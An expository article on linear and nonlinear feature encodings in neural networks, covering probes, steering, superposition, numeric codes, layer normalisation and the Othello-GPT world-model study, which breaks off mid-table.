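# Linear and nonlinear feature encodings in neural networks

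## What it means to encode a quantity linearly

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called vectors, that carry information about the input, such as the year a sentence mentions, the colour of an object in a picture, or whether a film review is favourable. A linear encoding represents such a property as a direction, meaning one fixed vector that is multiplied by an amount and added to whatever else the network holds at that moment. A nonlinear encoding uses some other shape, such as a position on a circle or the length of a vector regardless of its direction. Many methods for inspecting and altering large language models assume linear encodings, so it matters which quantities are encoded linearly, and in what sense.

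The idea goes back to word embeddings, vectors that a model learns for individual words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the linear representation hypothesis, the general claim that networks represent features of the input as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also recall that the early evidence was less consistent than the king and queen example suggests. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75 percent of one collection of such analogies and under 30 percent of a larger one.

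### Activations and how to read or change them

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. One such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The activation vector is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one input position (roughly, one word of a text). In a large language model it has thousands of entries, but the example here uses two. Suppose a toy network has the activation vector (9, 5) when it processes "1950" in a sentence about a war.

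Transformers, the design behind current language models, keep a running activation vector at each position. Every layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream. If the stream holds (4, 2) and a layer outputs (5, 3), the stream becomes (9, 5).

A feature is a property of the input that the activations carry. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function from texts to numbers, which exists whether or not any model computes it. The toy network has two features. The first, x, is the year, measured in decades since 1900, so 1950 gives x = 5. The second, y, is how strongly the text concerns war, with y = 3 for this sentence.

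Researchers use three basic operations on such a vector. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, fitted to recorded activations to read a feature. In the toy network, the first number minus the second plus one gives the year, so (9, 5) gives 9 − 5 + 1 = 5, or 1950. Steering adds a vector to the activations during a run to change the output. Adding (2, 0) to (9, 5) gives (11, 5), for which the probe gives 7, or 1970. Patching replaces part of the activation vector with its value on another input, to test whether the model uses that part. For example, a peaceful sentence about 1920 gives (3, 2). Patching only its year into (9, 5) gives (6, 5), which changes the year to 1920 and leaves war at 3.

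### The definition, and why reading and writing need different vectors

A network encodes a scalar x linearly when its activation vector h has the form

h = b + x·v + (contributions of other features)

where b is a fixed baseline and v is the encoding direction. The matching readout is w·h + c: multiply each entry of h by the corresponding entry of w, add up the products, and add a constant c. In the toy network b is (1, 2), v is (1, 0), and war contributes y times (1, 1). For a violent 1950 that makes (1, 2) + 5·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (9, 5).

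Using v itself as the readout returns only the first number, which also depends on war, so it can't recover the year. For example, 1920 with war at 3 and 1950 with no war both give 6. A correct readout has to respond to v but not to (1, 1), and in two dimensions only w = (1, −1) does so at the right scale, with c = 1. The year doesn't affect the second number, but the readout needs it to subtract war's contribution to the first.

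Garg and colleagues make this point with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. They also prove that, in many dimensions, a feature's encoding and readout vectors can be almost perpendicular even while the encoding vectors of different features all point in nearly the same direction. A readout must avoid the encoding directions of the other features. The vectors w and v have to coincide only if both kinds of vector have length one and the readout error goes to zero.

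Confusing them leads to errors in steering. Suppose a researcher fits a probe, finds w = (1, −1), and steers by adding it to the vector (9, 5), which gives (10, 4). This moves the year by two decades instead of one and lowers war from 3 to 2.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features whose presence or absence can be determined with a flat boundary from features that a weighted sum plus a constant recovers with small error on every input. The weaker property is of limited use to later layers. Suppose the readout is anywhere up to 0.4 for absent features and at least 0.6 for present ones. A boundary at 0.5 sorts them perfectly, but a later layer that adds the readouts of two absent features can get 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 it might get from one present feature.

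The discussion so far has assumed a dimension for every feature, but large models presumably represent far more features than they have dimensions. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network gives features nearly perpendicular directions that overlap slightly. As a crude example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, with coefficient 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. When the first two features are both active with coefficient 1, the reading for each is 0.5, half its true strength. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

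Random directions overlap less as the number of dimensions grows. In a thousand dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions are needed to represent m features when at most k are active, each with a coefficient between −1 and 1. If every overlap is below ε/k, the k active features together disturb a reading by less than ε. For a fixed ε, random directions achieve this with roughly k² log m dimensions. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number of active features requires about four times as many dimensions. A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k), so features can be stored linearly in fewer dimensions than are needed to read them linearly.

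Overlap can also help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Because of overlap, the presence of "December" in a list added to the network's output for "Christmas", which improved the reconstruction because the two words tend to occur together.

### Four claims that share a name

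When a paper reports that a feature is linear, it may be reporting any of these:

- Constant offsets: inputs that differ only in the feature have activation vectors that differ by the same vector each time.
- Linear readout: a weighted sum of activations plus a constant gives the feature.
- Additive composition: the activation vector is a baseline plus fixed directions, each times a coefficient.
- Confinement to a subspace: whatever the feature does to the activations stays within a line, a plane or some other flat space of few dimensions.

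An encoding can be linear in one of these senses but not another. Suppose a network stores x as (x, x²). The first entry gives x exactly, but going from 1 to 2 shifts the vector by (1, 3) and going from 2 to 3 shifts it by (1, 5), so there is no constant offset. The three features in the plane combine additively but have no exact linear readout. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that days of the week are encoded around a circle. The circle lies in a plane, but no weighted sum of the vector's entries gives the angle.

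Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that even where all the claims hold, they concern different mathematical objects. Their test is a change of coordinates. Rewrite the network so that an internal vector h becomes Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t a fixed shift, and adjust the following weights to compensate. The outputs stay the same. An offset v becomes Av, since t cancels in the subtraction. A readout has to change the opposite way, to the inverse transpose of A times w, or it would no longer return the same number. (A "group action" is a specified family of such changes together with the rule by which each one acts on an object.)

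Suppose we stretch the first coordinate in the toy network by a factor of ten, so that (9, 5) becomes (90, 5). The encoding direction grows from (1, 0) to (10, 0), and the readout shrinks from (1, −1) to (0.1, −1). The network's behaviour doesn't change, and 9 − 5 + 1 still gives 5. But the cosine similarity between the two vectors, a common measure of whether a probe and a steering vector have found "the same direction", falls from 0.71 to 0.10.

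The other two claims also hold after the rewriting. In additive composition, the directions transform as offsets do and the coefficients stay the same. A subspace keeps its dimension, but the angles within it may change. None of the four claims needs an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles), though the evidence for them often relies on one.

Yao and colleagues' main example is the "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024. Arditi's group computed the difference between two average activation vectors. In one experiment they added this vector at its full length, which set the size of the change to the activations. In another they removed the activations' component along it, which depends only on the vector's direction. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions worked. They object mainly to the wording of the conclusion, that there is a single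 direction for refusal, which they consider stronger than either experiment supports.

They consider the obvious reply that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model one actually has. They agree, but hold that anyone who generalises beyond that training run must first show that the geometry recurs in other runs. The argument seems strongest for attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer by comparing "query" vectors with "key" vectors. In the standard design, any invertible change to the queries, with a matching change to the keys, leaves the model's function intact. These changes do not affect the residual stream, where most of the directions studied in this literature are found.

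In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch observes that parallel offsets, probes and steering vectors have no evident connection. He then shows that the three notions coincide under an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, such as the sex a word refers to and the language it is in. But Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only a model's final layer, and that the supporting evidence has weakened because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

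### Value and intensity

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that the 2022 definition of a linear representation, which he co-wrote, conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now uses "linear" only for the mathematical behaviour and gives two criteria for it. Composition as addition means that the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations. Intensity as scaling means that a more strongly present feature is represented by the same vector multiplied by a larger number. He tentatively suggested a further criterion, that a linear function should recover the intensity up to some noise.

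Addition alone preserves which features are present but not how they relate. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the example of a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck, which would both have the same sum.

A feature can be linear by Olah's criteria and still occupy several dimensions. Its possible values may form a curve or surface, called a feature manifold, as long as each point on it extends into a ray from the baseline. Intensity increases with distance along a ray, and the ray's direction determines the meaning.

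Doubling the year's contribution in the toy network, from 5·(1, 0) to 10·(1, 0), changes the encoded year from 1950 to 2000. If scaling represents intensity, doubling should instead make 1950 more strongly present. So although the code h = b + x·v has a perfect readout and constant offsets, it fails one of Olah's two criteria, unless the feature is taken to be "lateness", which can come in degrees.

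The problem is that the coefficients for war and the year measure different things. War's coefficient y is an intensity, which is how strongly a feature is present, so doubling it means more war. The year's coefficient x is a value, the number that a quantity takes, and doubling it gives a different year. An intensity of zero means that the feature is absent, but x = 0 means the year 1900. A network that encoded the year only as x·v therefore could not distinguish a text about 1900 from a text with no year in it.

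Prieto and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between presence-coding features, which indicate that something is there, and value-coding features, from which a weighted sum recovers a real number. Their example of a scaling failure is a network that stores the cosine of an angle, where doubling a stored value of 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle.

They also trained a small network to judge the relative position of pairs of American cities, for instance that Seattle lies north-west of Denver. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it had not seen, explaining 98 percent of their variance. Keeping only the embedding directions that carry the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent. Removing only those directions lowered it to 22 percent, no better than guessing among four quadrants. So a network can depend almost entirely on values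 that it encodes linearly, even though scaling those values would change the cities' locations.

Whether an encoding is linear also depends on how the feature is defined, a caveat that Elhage and colleagues included with their original definition. If h = b + x·v, then h is linear in x but not in log x. Going from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 are equal steps in log x, but they shift h by 9v and 90v. h is not linear in x² either, since equal steps in x² from 0 to 100 to 200 shift it by 10v and then by about 4v. Similarly, a model that plays Othello seemed to encode the board nonlinearly when researchers labelled the pieces "black" and "white", but they found a linear encoding when they relabelled them "mine" and "yours".

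The data may not be enough to determine whether a network linearly encodes a quantity or its logarithm. Between 1900 and 2000, the logarithm of the year deviates from a straight line by less than one year, so we can't use a probe with an error of several years to distinguish the two encodings. They would be easy to distinguish for city populations, which range from thousands to millions.

### Strong, weak and testable versions

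Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are linear directions. The strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported but the strong form was speculative, because finding more linear features does little to show that a network has no other kind.

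Lee and colleagues shorten the strong form to "all features" and count it as refuted by circular codes and a few other cases. One good counterexample refutes "all" but not "the vast majority", and there is no agreed way to count features. No observation could refute the weak form, because any counterexample can be classed as a feature outside the "some".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, postulate additive composition and derive predictions from it. They write the activation vector as f(x) = Az(x), where x now stands for the whole input text, the columns of A are fixed directions, and z(x) lists non-negative coefficients, few of them active at once. They prove that if such a description exists and the inputs are varied enough, any description with fewer directions must use at least twice as many of them on some input.

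A further theorem predicts that sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of directions from activations, should keep finding the same common features as the dictionaries grow. On two large text-embedding models, about 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, while principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, mostly produced no shared features. These results give decent support to additive composition as an approximation. But the coefficients are meant to measure the presence of a concept, so the test provides evidence about intensities and very little about how a model represents a value like 1950.

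The survey by Lee and colleagues takes a narrower route and asks researchers to make one claim at a time. Their definition fixes a model, a location in it (a layer, for instance), a feature and a distribution of data, along with a loss function and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and constant b satisfy

average loss between W·h + b and the true feature ≤ ε.

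A claim that a model encodes the year linearly might specify the model, its twelfth layer, news sentences that mention a year, and an average error of at most five years. A claim this specific can be tested and found false. It requires only that a linear readout recover the year x to within that error, so it is weaker than the equation h = b + x·v + (other features). For example, activations on the curve (x, x²) would pass the test with no error, because their first coordinate is x.

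Lee and colleagues call this the formation of a representation and distinguish it from the representation's use. To show that a model uses a representation, a researcher intervenes on the activations and checks that the output changes as it would if the feature had been different. For example, adding 2v should make the model continue as though the text had mentioned 1970. Probing alone cannot establish this. If every later weight on the first number in the toy network were zero, the probe would still return 1950, but steering along v would not change the output.

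## Four codes for a number and what scaling does to each

Activation vectors vary greatly in length inside a transformer. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and found that vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, in some models enormously. Steering can also change a vector's length. Whether a number encoded in the vector survives such a change depends on the code used.

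Four codes simple enough to build by hand behave very differently when their vectors are scaled or added. A linear code multiplies a fixed direction by the number, and a periodic code places the number on a circle. A packed code fits two numbers into one, and a magnitude code uses only the length of a vector. For each code, we can double the vector, halve it or add two vectors, then work out what a decoder built for the original code would return.

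### A linear code

When the text doesn't mention war, the toy network's activation vector is (1, 2) + x·(1, 0). The year 1950 (x = 5) gives (6, 2), and the probe (first number minus second plus one) returns 5. Doubling the vector gives (12, 4), for which the probe returns 9 instead of 10. Halving it gives (3, 1), for which the probe returns 3 instead of 2.5. Adding the vectors for 1920 and 1950, (3, 2) and (6, 2), gives (9, 4), for which the probe returns 6 instead of 2 + 5 = 7.

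All three discrepancies come from the constant. Doubling the vector doubles the baseline (1, 2) as well as the year's contribution, while the probe still adds 1. In general, if a probe with constant c returns x for a vector, it returns ax + (1 − a)c after we scale the vector by a. If we subtract the baseline first, 1950 becomes (5, 0), and the three operations give exactly 10, 2.5 and 7. Olah allows for this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, noting that a bias can shift the zero point of every feature. Averaging needs no correction because the two half baselines add up to one full baseline. Half of (9, 4) is (4.5, 2), which the probe reads as 3.5, midway between 2 and 5.

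*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) builds a language model on a linear code. It replaces every number in the text with the same placeholder token and multiplies that token's embedding by the number. This code starts without a baseline, so the vector for −3 is the negative of the vector for 3, and doubling a number doubles the length of its vector.

Noise shifts a linear reading by an amount that doesn't depend on x. The errors are usually small but hardly ever zero. For example, in one of Golkar and colleagues' tests, the model had to look up a number in a short dictionary written out in the text. xVal had a mean squared error of 0.003, against 0.007 for a code with a separate token for each of 28,800 numbers. But xVal got three significant figures right only 6 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for the separate tokens.

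### A periodic code

With a period of 10, each unit spans 36 degrees of the circle, so the value 3 is at 108 degrees, the point (cos 108°, sin 108°) = (−0.31, 0.95). To decode a whole number, a network can take the dot product of the activation vector with each of the points for 0 to 9 and choose the number whose point gives the largest result. The vector for 3 has a dot product of 1 with its own point and 0.81 with the points for 2 and 4.

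Doubling the vector gives (−0.62, 1.90). All ten scores double, so 3 still wins, and for the same reason it wins after halving. Scaling by a positive number therefore changes the intensity of the feature and leaves its value alone. This is what Olah's criterion of intensity as scaling asks for, and what the linear code for the year failed to provide. (A negative factor does change the value. Multiplying by −1 moves 3 to the opposite side of the circle, where 8 is.)

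Adding the vectors for 3 and 4 gives (−1.12, 1.54), which has an intensity of 1.90 and lies at 126 degrees, the angle for 3.5. Vector addition averages the values instead of summing them, and it averages along the shorter arc of the circle. The vectors for 9 and 1 add up to a vector that decodes as 0, whereas the ordinary average of 9 and 1 is 5. The vectors for 3 and 8 point in opposite directions and cancel, so their sum encodes no value.

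To get 7 from 3 and 4, the network has to add the angles, 108 + 144 = 252 degrees. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, prove that multiplication does this, if we treat each cosine and sine as the two parts of a complex number. Written out for angles a and b, the product is

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

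sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

If b is fixed, as in "add 4", cos b and sin b are constants, so the right-hand sides are weighted sums of cos a and sin a. One weight matrix can therefore add a fixed amount exactly, by rotating the circle. If both numbers depend on the input, the network has to multiply activations together, which layers of weighted sums and ReLUs can only approximate.

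Doubling a value means doubling its angle. The value 3 moves from 108 degrees to 216, which represents 6. The value 7 moves from 252 degrees to 504, a full turn plus 144 degrees, so the result is 4, the last digit of 14. Halving has no single correct answer because 4 and 14 share a point, but their halves, 2 and 7, are on opposite sides of the circle.

Intensity still matters when there is noise. If the vector has length 1, noise that pushes it sideways by 0.1 turns it by 5.7 degrees, an error of 0.16 in the value. The same push turns a vector half as long by 11.3 degrees and nearly doubles the error, to 0.31.

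### Several periods together

A circle of period 10 puts 3 and 13 at the same point, but combining several circles with different periods can separate them. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues, 2023) represents a number by its remainders on division by each period. With periods 3, 5 and 7, the number 20 has remainders 2, 0 and 6. To recover the number, start with the multiples of 5 below 105 that leave 6 on division by 7. These are 20, 55 and 90, and only 20 leaves 2 on division by 3. Because no two of the periods share a factor greater than 1, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that every whole number from 0 to 104 has a different combination of remainders. The decoder needs only 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 stored points instead of 105.

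The decoder recovers the correct number only if every remainder is right. If noise changes the last remainder from 6 to 5, the decoder returns 5 instead of 20. Kymn and colleagues reduce this risk by spreading each number over hundreds or thousands of vector entries, and their decoder's capacity declines only gradually as they add noise to the angles.

Vector addition also fails in a new way, because the sum of the vectors for two nearby numbers can decode as a number far from both. Suppose each remainder has its own circle and we add the vectors for 0 and 4. On each circle, the sum points to the midpoint of the shorter arc, which is 0.5 on the circle of period 3, 4.5 on the circle of period 5 and 5.5 on the circle of period 7. The number below 105 that fits all three is 54.5. Positive scaling still leaves the decoded number unchanged.

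*FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues) instead uses periods that match decimal digits. For the number 18, the first two entries of the embedding give its position on a circle of period 10, and the next two give its position on a circle of period 100. The period-100 circle distinguishes 18 from 8 or 28. The period-10 circle gives the last digit more precisely, since one unit covers 36 degrees on it and only 3.6 on the other. The design imitates codes that language models learn on their own. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the models' number embeddings show periods of 2, 5 and 10.

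It is less clear how well such codes support multiplication. Kymn and colleagues multiply two encoded numbers entry by entry, without decoding them. Kreitner and colleagues prove that a code with decimal periods has no such shortcut, and that a network must in effect recover the digits, do long multiplication, carry, and encode the result again. These results are compatible because Kymn and colleagues restrict their numbers to integers. With fractions, two numbers can coincide on a circle when their products do not. On a circle of period 10, 3.5 and 13.5 coincide, but multiplying them by 1.5 gives 5.25 and 20.25, which fall at different points. When Kreitner and colleagues trained small language models on arithmetic with fractions and numbers of widely varying size, the models using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. Encoding the logarithm of each number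 would make multiplication easy, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but it would make addition hard.

### A packed code

Elhage and colleagues describe a code that stores two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, in a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Z is a whole number and ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. The formula divides the range of x into Z equal bins and records only which bin x falls in. It then uses y as the position within that bin's share of t, much as 57 can hold 5 in its tens digit and 7 in its units digit.

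With Z = 3, x = 0.4 and y = 0.5, Zx is 1.2, which rounds down to 1, so t = (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. The decoder multiplies t by 3 to get 1.5. The whole part, 1, is the bin, so x lies between 0.33 and 0.67 and the best guess is 0.5. The fractional part, 0.5, is y.

Halving t from 0.5 to 0.25 makes 3t = 0.75, which decodes as bin 0 with y = 0.75. This lowers x from about 0.5 to about 0.17 but raises y from 0.5 to 0.75. Doubling t from 0.5 to 1 is worse, because it gives bin 3, which doesn't exist. Adding two values can also carry from y into the bin number, as with decimal digits. For example, t = 0.1 and t = 0.3 are both in bin 0, with y = 0.3 and y = 0.9, but their sum, 0.4, decodes as bin 1 with y = 0.2.

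The decoder multiplies noise by Z along with the signal, so an error of 0.01 in t becomes an error of 0.03 in y. The error can be much larger near the edge of a bin. The decoder decodes t = 0.66 as bin 1 with y = 0.98, but t = 0.67 as bin 2 with y = 0.01. A larger Z records x more finely, but it also amplifies the noise and adds bin edges.

A network of weighted sums and ReLUs can't compute the code exactly, because rounding down jumps at each edge and the network's output can't jump. Elhage and colleagues replace each jump with a steep straight segment of width ε. For a jump at a, two ReLUs are enough:

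(ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − ε)) / ε

This expression is 0 up to a, rises to 1 over a distance ε and stays at 1. Values of x on the slope cause errors. Halfway up the first slope, the bin number is 0.5 instead of 0 or 1, so if y is 0.2 then 3t = 0.7, which decodes as bin 0 with y = 0.7. Decoding also needs steep segments, because y drops from 1 to 0 wherever t crosses an edge.

The code can still be worth using despite these errors. Elhage and colleagues drew x and y uniformly at random and compared the packed code with two linear codes that also use a single number, one that keeps only x or y and one that stores their average. The packed code had the lower mean squared error even with Z as small as 3 and segments as wide as 0.1.

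There is so much room for error because a packed code with perfect jumps is far more accurate than the simpler alternatives. Keeping x and always guessing 0.5 for y gives an average squared error, summed over the two numbers, of 1/12, or about 0.083. Storing the average of x and y and using it as the guess for both gives the same error. A packed code with perfect jumps and Z = 3 recovers y exactly and places x in the middle of its bin, for an error of 1/108, or about 0.009.

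Noise in t reduces that advantage. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 pushes about 1.6 percent of values across one of the two inner edges, and each crossing causes an error in y of almost its whole range. This adds about 0.016 to the error, more than the rounding of x does, but the total remains well below 0.083.

The comparison also favours packing because it allows only one dimension and keeps both numbers active all the time, and superposition works badly under those conditions. It leaves out the neurons needed to write and read the code, which Elhage and colleagues estimate at 12 per bin, or 36 for Z = 3. Partly for that reason, they expect large models to make little use of such codes.

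### A magnitude code

In a magnitude code, the vector's length is the value, whatever its direction. The vector (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so it encodes 5. Doubling it gives (6, 8), which encodes 10, and halving it gives a value of 2.5. If the vector always pointed the same way, this would be a linear code without a baseline.

When a vector's length encodes a number, adding two vectors adds their values only if they point in the same direction. Adding (3, 4) to itself gives (6, 8), which encodes 10, as a linear code would. Adding it to (4, −3), which also has length 5, gives (7, 1), which encodes about 7.07. Adding it to (−3, −4) gives 0. The sum of two vectors can encode anything from the absolute difference of their values to the sum.

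No weighted sum plus a constant can read a number stored as a vector's length. To return 5 for both (3, 4) and (−3, −4), the weighted part would have to be zero for both and the constant would have to be 5. It would then also return 5 for (6, 8), whose length is 10. A decoder has to square the entries or do something equivalent. The vector's direction can carry other information, and researchers have found small recurrent networks that use length in this way to remember sequences.

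Noise along the vector changes its length by the full amount of the noise, but in two dimensions sideways noise barely changes the length. A sideways push of 0.1 lengthens (3, 4) from 5 to 5.001. In many dimensions, almost all noise is sideways, and the small increases add up. Adding noise of about 0.1 to each entry of a thousand-dimensional vector typically increases its length from 5 to 5.9. A decoder could correct for this if the noise level were constant.

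### What layer normalisation removes

Transformers usually rescale an activation vector before each layer uses it. Layer normalisation, the original method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation. Geometrically, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, this removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1) and rescales the remainder to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Each entry then gets a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the removal step. This makes little difference in practice, because the vectors in all seven models Gupta and colleagues studied were already nearly perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1) on average.

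The learned scale and shift can't restore the original length, because they are the same for every vector. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) gives the length before those adjustments as exactly √d. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that the length is then at most √d, and close to it if the constant is small. Only very short vectors end up noticeably shorter than √d.

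A layer can't read a pure magnitude code after RMSNorm. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8), for example, have the same direction, so RMSNorm makes them identical. The residual stream keeps the unnormalised vector, but each layer works on a normalised copy and can't recover the length from it. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) reports that virtually all modern networks use normalisation layers, so this problem applies widely, though the paper also shows that transformers can do without them.

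A linear code without a baseline loses nearly as much. After normalisation, 5·v and 10·v are the same, and only the sign of the number survives. What saves xVal is that the model adds a position vector to the number's embedding before the first normalisation. Golkar and colleagues work out the result for a simplified case, in which the two vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The normalised vector's component along the number's direction is then

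x / √(1 + x²)

which is 0.71 for x = 1, 0.89 for x = 2, 0.98 for x = 5 and 0.995 for x = 10. The order survives, but large numbers crowd together, so Golkar and colleagues limited their inputs to the range from −5 to 5. Kreitner and colleagues needed numbers from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. They compressed them logarithmically into xVal's range, and the resulting models did poorly on every task, mainly for lack of precision.

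The baseline that spoiled the scaling arithmetic therefore lets a linear code survive normalisation, and a longer baseline preserves it better. If the rest of the activation vector has length 50 instead of 1, the formula becomes x / √(2500 + x²), which for x = 5 is within 1 percent of x/50. In a large model the rest of the vector includes every other feature, so it is probably long compared with any one contribution. In that case the code stays nearly linear, although its scale varies somewhat between inputs as the total length changes.

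A periodic code keeps its value under rescaling, because the value depends on the ratio of a sine to a cosine. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor and leaves the angle unchanged. Kreitner and colleagues point out that sine and cosine pairs also have a constant length, so changing the number doesn't affect how much normalisation rescales the vector. Normalisation removes the absolute intensity but keeps the intensity relative to other features.

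A packed code decodes correctly only if its scale stays fixed, and normalisation changes the scale whenever other features change the length of the vector. If normalisation shrinks t from 0.5 to 0.45, the decoder returns the correct bin, 1, but y = 0.35 instead of 0.5. If it shrinks t to 0.3, the decoder returns bin 0 and y = 0.9. Normalisation would preserve the ratio of t to a reference entry of known size, but the decoder would then have to divide one activation by another before unpacking the result.

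### The codes compared

| Code | Doubling the vector | Adding two vectors | Noise | Network needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Doubles the value, once the constant is removed | Adds the values, once the constants are removed | Same error at every value | One weighted sum plus a constant |
| Periodic | Same value, twice the intensity | Averages the values on each circle; several circles together can give a distant number | Turns the angle, more so for short vectors; one wrong remainder can change the number completely | Comparison with stored points on each circle, then a step that combines the circles |
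| Packed | Changes both numbers, and y can fall as t rises | Adds the fine parts and carries into the bin number | Z times larger in y, with jumps at the edges of bins | Steep segments; about 36 neurons to write and read the code when Z = 3 |
| Magnitude | Doubles the value | Adds the values only if the directions match | Small for sideways noise in few dimensions; lengthens the vector in many | Squares of the entries or an equivalent nonlinear function |

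## The Othello board: a code that looked nonlinear and was not

Othello is a two-player game, black against white, on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change squares far from where the disc lands, and a disc can change colour several times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, to predict the next move in an Othello game from the moves so far. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, since the four in the centre are full from the start. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, with no information about the rules or the board. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93 percent of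 the time before training and 0.01 percent after. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues retrained the network without any game that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

To test whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation vector. Linear probes were wrong on 20 to 23 percent of squares, depending on the layer, which is not much better than the 27 to 29 percent they got on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which has a layer of ReLUs between the activations and the answer, was wrong on only 1.7 percent at the best layer. On the untrained network it was still wrong about 26 percent of the time, so the probe wasn't simply computing the board from the moves.

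The linear probes may have learned very little about colour, even though their accuracy was nearly 80 percent. About 53 percent of the squares in the data are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right 53 + 23.5 = 76.5 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the board state. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one square changed, and repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network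 evidently computed the board and used it, yet linear probes could not recover it. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

This was evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah discussed it with Martin Wattenberg, who had co-written both the Othello paper and *Toy Models of Superposition*. Olah predicted that the network linearly encoded different features from the ones the researchers had probed for, and that the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from those features. Wattenberg thought the code was nonlinear. Olah's prediction was informal, but he made it when the available evidence favoured a nonlinear code.

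Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had the same idea independently and tested it in about 20 hours. Nanda recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the clue came from neurons that were active on every other move. One of them seemed to respond on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. This pattern makes sense if the neuron detects that D1 holds a disc of the player who is not about to move and E2 a disc of the player who is, but not if it detects fixed colours.

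Nanda therefore trained one linear probe on the positions with black to move and another on those with white to move. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites. The network encodes whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. This suits the task, because the network predicts moves for both players, and swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's.

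A disc's colour depends on who is to move and whether the disc belongs to that player. Let p be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, and let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The disc is black when p and m are equal and white when they differ. This is an exclusive-or, a function of two yes-or-no inputs that depends only on whether they agree.

If the network encodes p and m linearly, its activation vector is a baseline plus p·u plus m·v, for two fixed vectors u and v. Any weighted sum of the vector's entries, plus a constant, then reduces to αp + βm + γ for some numbers α, β and γ. The four possible cases are:

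| Player to move | Disc is | Colour | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (p = 1) | Mine (m = 1) | Black | α + β + γ |
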